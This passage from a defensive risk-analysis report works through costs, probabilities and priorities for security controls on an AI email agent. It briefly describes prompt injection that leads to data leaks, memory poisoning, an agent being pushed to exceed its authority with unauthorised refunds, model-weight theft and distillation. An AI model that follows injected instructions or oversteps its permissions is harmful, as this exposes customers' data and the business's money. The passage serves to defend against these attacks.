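The CIS method measures how many attack techniques each safeguard addresses, though CIS says it measures "which Safeguards are most effective overall". The main criticism of such mappings is that a weak control gets the same credit as a strong one.

Suppose an attacker must complete five steps for an attack to succeed. One company has a control on every step, but each control stops the attacker only 10% of the time, independently of the others. Another has a single control that stops the attacker 95% of the time.

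| | Five weak controls | One strong control |
|---|---|---|
| Steps covered | 100% | 20% |
| Chance that the attack succeeds | 59% (0.9^5) | 5% |

The company with five times the coverage is about twelve times as likely to suffer a successful attack. A mapping can also miss alternative routes, as Cline's approval rule did, and a count of techniques gives a rare method the same weight as a common one.

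People who use these mappings can reply that a control has to exist before it can be effective. Mapping takes little effort, finds attack steps that nobody is defending, and can cover far more techniques than anyone could test. The CIS model also partly addresses the complaint about rare methods, because it includes a separate analysis of techniques used in common attacks. Curtis Dukes of CIS told Government Technology that linking safeguards to real attacks makes it easier for organisations to decide whether they must implement a particular safeguard.

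This is a good argument for using a mapping to find gaps, but not for using it to rank controls. The furniture shop could use a mapping to draw up a shortlist, then test each control on it against the attack.

Certificates have the same problem. One of HITRUST's suggested measures is the percentage of AI threats that a company has correctly documented. A shop could score 100% even if fraudsters regularly hijacked its agent. HITRUST does also ask for reviews, tests or audits of whether controls work. Khan points out that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, a common security audit, while his warning went unanswered.

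AIUC's submission distinguishes certification, which means that a company meets specified criteria, from assurance, which means checking that controls work in a particular deployment. Its example, which also fits the furniture shop, is an agent that tries to make an unauthorised refund. Evidence that controls exist would include settings that restrict the agent's tools, limits on transactions and records of each tool call. To find out whether the controls work, an independent tester tries to get the agent to exceed its authority.

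Buyers still need to check who did the testing. Under AIUC-1, outside auditors assess the controls, but AIUC accredits those auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser adds that AIUC sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC would bear.

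Zeltser also warns that the vendor chooses which agent to certify. A certificate for an agent that only answers questions is little help to a furniture shop that wants an agent that issues refunds. A shop buying a certified agent should ask which tools, model version and data the audit covered, and request the latest quarterly test results.

### Measuring whether controls prevent incidents

Testing shows how a control performs against attacks the tester thought of. To find out whether it prevents incidents in practice, researchers have to compare organisations that have the control with similar ones that don't.

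Insurers are well placed to judge whether a control works because they know about customers who never made a claim as well as those who did. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops whose AI agents can open only one customer's record at a time, and 1,000 whose agents can open them all. If five shops in the first group and 20 in the second make a claim within a year, restricting access looks worthwhile. The insurer would still have to account for other differences, since a shop that restricts its agent may also train its staff better and update its software sooner.

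Such comparisons are harder for AI systems, which are new and change quickly. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, two AIUC representatives discuss why insurers are starting to exclude AI-related risks and why historical loss data no longer works for them. If policies exclude those risks, insurers will also have fewer claims to study. AIUC benefits from the view that older methods are inadequate, but the shortage of comparable history is a real difficulty.

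Figures about breached companies alone don't show how well a control works. AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* cites IBM's finding that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach in its 2026 study lacked proper access controls. The significance of this figure depends on how many organisations in general lack them. If that share is also 92%, organisations with and without the controls were equally likely to have a breach. If it's 60%, organisations without them were nearly eight times as likely to have one. Investigators may also judge access controls more harshly once they know that somebody got past them.

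A company that runs hundreds of similar agents could produce better evidence itself. It could add a control to a random half of them and compare attempted and successful attacks over several months before extending the control to the rest. It would need to log both groups equally well, because an unnoticed attack would otherwise count as one that the control prevented.

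## Setting priorities, with a worked example

A control can work well and still cost more than the harm it prevents. To choose between controls, a defender has to compare how likely each attack is, how much damage it would do and what it would cost to prevent. The simplest way is to express everything in money per year.

### Expected loss and net benefit

An attack's expected yearly loss is the probability that it will succeed within a year, multiplied by the loss if it does. A 5% chance of losing $600,000 is an expected loss of $30,000. A control's net benefit is the expected loss it avoids minus its cost. A $10,000 control that halved this risk would avoid $15,000 of expected loss, giving a net benefit of $5,000.

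*The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) applies this method, under its older name, annual loss expectancy, to AI-specific threats such as training data poisoning. The loss includes direct costs, repairs, fines and damage to the company's reputation.

For an agent that acts thousands of times a day, *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) splits expected loss into parts that are easier to measure. The expected annual loss is N × q × (1 − d) × l, where N is the number of actions a year, q is the share that are unsafe attempts, d is the share of those attempts that controls stop in time, and l is the loss from each one that gets through. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year and one in 10,000 is an unsafe attempt, which makes ten attempts a year. If controls stop 90% of them, one gets through, and at a loss of $2,000 each, the expected loss is $2,000 a year.

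The same paper calculates losses from mistakes and from deliberate abuse separately. That makes sense because people who abuse a system respond to incentives. Suppose a customer gains $300 if a false refund claim goes undetected, loses $900 if the shop detects it, and gains nothing by being honest. The claim is worth making only if the chance of detection is below 25% (300 ÷ (300 + 900)). An anonymous fraudster loses nothing when an attempt fails, so even a high chance of detection gives them little reason to stop. Checking refunds after payment may deter customers, but the shop has to block fraudsters' claims before paying.

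### The threats to an email agent

Suppose the furniture shop has grown into a chain, and its agent still reads customers' email. These figures are invented:

| Threat | Yearly probability | Loss | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection that causes a data leak | 0.10 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Compromised software package | 0.05 | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| Poisoned memory | 0.03 | $300,000 | $9,000 |
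| Inference of training records | 0.002 | $100,000 | $200 |
| **Total** | | | **$79,200** |

In the last attack, someone works out from the model's answers what was in its training data. The chain trained its model on old letters from customers, so a successful attack would reveal private information.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, explains that the expected losses can be added even if the attacks tend to happen at the same time. But each loss must be counted only once. If a fraudster's email plants a false memory and the agent leaks addresses a week later, that leak must appear in only one row.

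### Turning evidence into a probability

The losses column is easier to fill in. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insuring AI agents, suggests extrapolating from the cost of similar incidents that didn't involve AI. A leaked customer list probably costs a business about the same whether the leak came from an agent or an ordinary bug.

Probabilities are harder to estimate. For published software flaws, the chain can start from EPSS scores and CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. For other attacks, it can't simply use public counts, because they miss some kinds of attack far more than others. It has to make an estimate and revise it as evidence comes in.

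Take poisoned memory, which MITRE had graded "demonstrated" in February 2026. Suppose the chain thinks there is a 25% chance that criminals have started using it against email agents. It puts its yearly risk at 9% if they have and 1% if they haven't. The weighted average is 3% (0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1%), which is the figure in the table.

Then someone reports a real theft by this method. If the victim's agent also read strangers' email, stored what it read and had access to customer records, the chain can be almost sure that criminals are using the method against agents like its own, so its estimate should rise to about 9%. If the victim was a coding assistant, the report is weaker evidence. Suppose such a report is three times as likely if criminals are also attacking email agents as if they aren't. The odds that they are attacking email agents then go from 1:3 to 1:1, and the estimate rises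 to 5%. The estimate should move further when the victim's system is more like the chain's.

The chain can learn more from testing its own agent than from an industry average. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards and setup.

The 10% figure for injection is still imprecise. A range such as 4% to 25% better reflects the uncertainty, and the chain can check whether it would make the same decision at both ends. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates how much AI adds to the risk of cyberattacks, warns against basing decisions directly on its numbers without further validation, because language models supplied some of the estimates. A security team that asks a chatbot for probabilities should be at least as careful.

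### Choosing the controls

The chain is considering four controls:

- **Limiting the agent's tool permissions** costs $15,000 a year and cuts the first three risks by 60%, 30% and 50%.
- **Package checks** cost $8,000 and cut the risk from compromised packages by 70%.
- **An input filter**, which looks for hostile instructions in email, costs $10,000 and cuts injection by 30% and poisoned memory by 20%.
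- **Private training** costs $50,000 and cuts inference of training records by 90%. It adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model.

Limiting permissions avoids $24,000 of expected loss from injection, $9,000 from packages and $4,500 from poisoned memory, for a total of $37,500. The net benefit is $22,500. The last two columns below show what each of the other controls would add after the chain limits permissions.

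| Control | Cost | Loss avoided alone | Net benefit alone | Loss avoided after limiting permissions | Net benefit after limiting permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | $15,000 | $37,500 | $22,500 | – | – |
| Package checks | $8,000 | $21,000 | $13,000 | $14,700 | $6,700 |
| Input filter | $10,000 | $13,800 | $3,800 | $5,700 | −$4,300 |
| Private training | $50,000 | $180 | −$49,820 | $180 | −$49,820 |

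The filter is worth buying on its own but not after the chain limits permissions. Limiting permissions reduces the expected loss from injection from $40,000 to $16,000, and from poisoned memory from $9,000 to $4,500. The filter would then avoid 30% of the remaining injection loss and 20% of the remaining poisoned-memory loss, or $5,700 in total, which is less than it costs. The best choice is to limit permissions and check packages, for a total net benefit of $29,200. Adding the filter would reduce that to $24,900.

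This calculation assumes the filter stops the same share of the remaining attacks as of the original ones. If it mainly catches attacks that limited permissions can't stop, it could still prevent up to $13,800 in losses and pay for itself, but it adds almost nothing if it catches the attacks they already stop. Vendors usually quote how a filter performs on its own, so the chain should also test it with the permissions already limited.

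Limited permissions rank high because they act on several threats at once. MITRE recommends permission settings against memory poisoning, credential theft, data destruction and supply-chain compromise through AI software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that narrowing what an agent may do reduces the expected harm even if the agent fails just as often.

With package checks in place, limiting permissions saves more than it costs at both ends of the range for injection, 4% and 25%. The filter loses money at 4%, but at 25% it would have a net benefit of $2,900 even after the chain limits permissions. The chain can therefore limit permissions now and spend its research time on the filter.

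*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* uses expected loss only as an extra check, so a favourable result can't override a veto or remove a mandatory control. The chain has to obey data-protection law even if breaking it looks cheaper.

### When nobody has recorded the attack

Suppose a chain of clinics uses the same agent, with a model trained on patients' letters. If someone extracted the letters, fines and claims would cost the chain $50 million. The probability of extraction is still 0.002 a year, and no such attack is on record.

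The expected loss is now $100,000 a year. Private training costs $50,000 and avoids $90,000 of that loss, for a net benefit of $40,000. The control is now worth buying, which it wasn't before, even though the evidence about attackers hasn't changed.

Dividing the cost of a control by the loss it would prevent gives the yearly probability of attack above which the control pays for itself. That threshold is 1 in 900 for private training at the clinics ($50,000 ÷ $45 million) and 56% for the furniture chain.

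The lack of recorded attacks isn't enough to show that the true figure is below 1 in 900. When no events occur in n trials, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, so the clinics would need about 2,700 years of experience without an attack, such as 2,700 similar agents running for a year each. This assumes that someone notices and reports every attack. If only one in ten became public, the clinics would need ten times as much experience.

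Anyone can justify any control by imagining a big enough loss, so the clinics should break the 0.002 probability into steps and check what they can. Perhaps there is a 4% chance that a capable attacker tries, a 10% chance that the method extracts the letters, and a 50% chance that this leads to the full loss. A tester can check the second figure by trying the method on a copy of the model. If it turns out to be 2%, the overall probability falls to 0.0004, and private training would cost more than it is expected to save.

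An attack that nobody has demonstrated deserves a control in three situations. One is when the loss would be very large or irreversible. A company can reasonably wait to learn from a first incident before adding a control against wrongful refunds, because it can make up the lost money. It shouldn't wait to protect patients' letters, because a leaked letter can't be made secret again.

Expected loss alone understates this problem because it treats a 1-in-500 chance of losing $50 million like a certain bill for $100,000. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a risk-averse company would also count the uncertainty as a cost. *R-BED* recommends a separate stress test to check whether the organisation could survive a severe but plausible event, without giving the event a probability. A business with $5 million in assets would fail this test for a $50 million loss.

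That business also has less incentive to protect the letters. It can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10,000 a year, and private training would save it $9,000. Most of the remaining harm falls on the patients. If the law leaves such losses with outsiders, a control that is worthwhile for society can look like a bad purchase to the company paying for it.

Waiting for evidence is also riskier when the control takes a long time to build. The furniture chain can limit permissions in days, so it can wait with little added risk. A company that needs a new building or specially designed chips could be exposed for years after the first recorded attack if it waits.

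The third situation is when protection is cheap. Suppose the furniture chain could remove customers' names from its training letters for $100 a year and cut the risk as much as private training does. This would avoid $180 in expected losses, so it would be worth doing even with the original loss of $100,000.

### Evidence first or precaution first

People in public policy also disagree about how much proof to demand before acting. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that highly committal policies need strong evidence of the risks they address. Major laws based on a poor understanding of those risks could do more harm than good.

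Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue similarly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for measures that restrict people who aren't responsible for the harm or that bypass normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from attacks through measures such as security testing for hospitals and power grids.

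*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure or have no precedent. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch. Nine successes in a row do not rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate as high as 28%.

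They say a lack of evidence may be a good reason to postpone rules about what developers can do with AI, but it is a reason to adopt rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and documentation of a developer's security measures. They don't argue for banning whatever someone fears. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for incident reporting, so the two sides are closer here than their slogans suggest.

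Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as observed harm. By that standard, a successful test attack on a copy of the clinics' model would be evidence, even if no criminal had ever tried the method.

### Testing both views on model weights

Someone who stole a leading model's weights could run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Such a theft is a good test of the two views because the loss could be huge, the strongest protection takes years to build, and the public record is limited.

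*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) identifies at least one case, and arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The press reports it cites describe leaks of models from Meta and Mistral, not break-ins by foreign states.

The record looks very different if it includes attacks on other targets. RAND lists 38 ways to attack a system that holds model weights, from stolen passwords to bribed employees, and reports that the vast majority have been used in real attacks. Many of the national security experts among the 32 experts it interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A defender who waits for published cases will therefore underestimate such attackers.

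RAND defines five levels of security. The first three are meant to stop amateurs, professional criminals and disloyal employees. An evidence-first defender should already accept most of the controls at these levels, because the attacks they prevent are common outside AI. These controls include keeping model weights on a few monitored servers and limiting who can reach them. Many also cost little compared with training a model.

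The main dispute is over Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard would require weights to be kept on a network with no outside connections, with physical limits on how fast data can leave. These requirements might make it impossible to train a model across several sites.

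Suppose this level of security would cost a developer an extra $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.2%. The spending would be worthwhile only if a theft would cause more than $25 billion in harm. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both now old models, so the cost of replacing a model may be far too small to justify the expense. Whether it is justified depends on the harm a thief could do with the weights, including to people outside the company.

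Kapoor and Narayanan argue that rivals can match leading models within months, so restricting access delays them only briefly. This suggests that the harm from theft would be limited, because stolen weights would quickly lose value if the thief could soon download something equally good. The argument is strong for models that companies already sell, but weaker for a model that a company keeps to itself to automate AI research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. A few months' lead could matter a great deal if the model helps build its successor.

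Resilience also has to meet the standard of evidence that its supporters set for precaution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, with little concrete evidence that most measures work for AI. Resilience may still be a good investment, but its supporters, like those of precaution, are asking governments to act before there is proof.

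Weight security also does not prevent distillation. Even keeping the weights on a network with no outside connections doesn't help if the developer sells answers from the same model to the public. The campaigns that US agencies blamed on Chinese companies in September targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok models as well as Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A developer with a limited budget should compare the benefit of spending the next dollar on guarding weights with that of spending it on detecting distillation.

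One compromise is to agree on responses in advance. The AI policy publication Transformer notes that the blueprint Bommasani and his co-authors want resembles "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was part of such a policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages saying that the standard covers attacks by criminals, corporate spies and employees, as well as untargeted state hacking. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by state-level attackers later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

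Such a promise works only if the developer can build the protection before the danger arrives. Thiergart and colleagues say that facilities and hardware security features take years to put in place. They want developers to prepare these slow parts now, so that by 2028 or 2029 they could switch on the full protection within six months of deciding to. Even that may be late, since the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach this level and warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more capable.

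The precautionary side has the better argument about the slow parts, such as buildings and hardware, because a developer that waits for a recorded theft before starting them will be too late to prevent it. The evidence-first side is right to question the burdensome daily restrictions. A developer can postpone those until it has a model that needs them, provided the slow parts are ready.

### When to change a priority

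The furniture chain will get new information long before it has good statistics. It can save work by writing down, next to each decision, the probability at which the decision would change:

| Decision | Probability used | Reconsider if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Limit permissions | Injection, 10% | Below about 3% |
| Check packages | Compromised package, 5% | Below about 3% |
| No input filter | Injection, 10% | Above about 19% |
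| No source labels on memory | Poisoned memory, 3% | Above about 6% |

Each threshold assumes the chain's other choices and estimates stay the same. The last row covers a new option, labeling everything in the agent's memory with its source and deleting old entries from strangers. This would cost $5,000 a year and cut the remaining risk from poisoned memory by 60%.

**When a register changes a technique's grade, the analyst should read the case behind the change.** If MITRE regraded memory poisoning as "realized" because of a theft from a similar email agent, the chain's estimate would rise from 3% to about 9%, and the memory labels would be worth buying. If the case involved a coding assistant, the estimate would rise to 5%, and the labels would not quite be worth buying. A change from "feasible" to "demonstrated" should move the estimate less, because a demonstration doesn't involve a real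 attacker. The analyst should also check when the attack took place, because the estimate may already account for an old case.

**A lack of public reports is weak evidence that an attack isn't being used.** Suppose there would be a 20% chance of a public report within a year if criminals were using memory poisoning against email agents. After a year without one, the chain should lower its estimate only from 3% to about 2.7%. A test showing that the attack no longer works would better justify a large reduction, as would a change that removes something the attack relies on. For example, if the chain switches off the agent's long-term memory, the estimate in that row falls to zero.

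**A change in exposure is a reason to recalculate, even if the attackers haven't changed.** Suppose the chain buys two competitors of the same size and its agent starts reading three times as much email. If each of the three businesses independently has a 10% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 27% (1 − 0.9³). That is above the 19% threshold for the filter the chain rejected, which would now have a net benefit of about $3,900.

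AIUC lists other reasons for a review, including a new model, new tools or permissions, different data, a new supplier and a near miss. It also suggests tracking how many records an agent can access, how much money it can move and how long staff would need to detect and reverse a mistake. An increase in any of these can raise the loss from an incident without changing its probability. For instance, if the agent gained access to customers' bank details, the $400,000 figure for a leak would immediately be too low.

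AIUC generally prefers to reassess only what a change affects, as long as the company can show that the rest is unaffected. A new package supplier would require recalculating the second row, while a new model could affect all four. The chain should also recalculate before it removes a control. If it gave the agent broad permissions again to speed up refunds, the expected loss from injection would return to $40,000, and the filter would save more than it costs even at the original volume of email.
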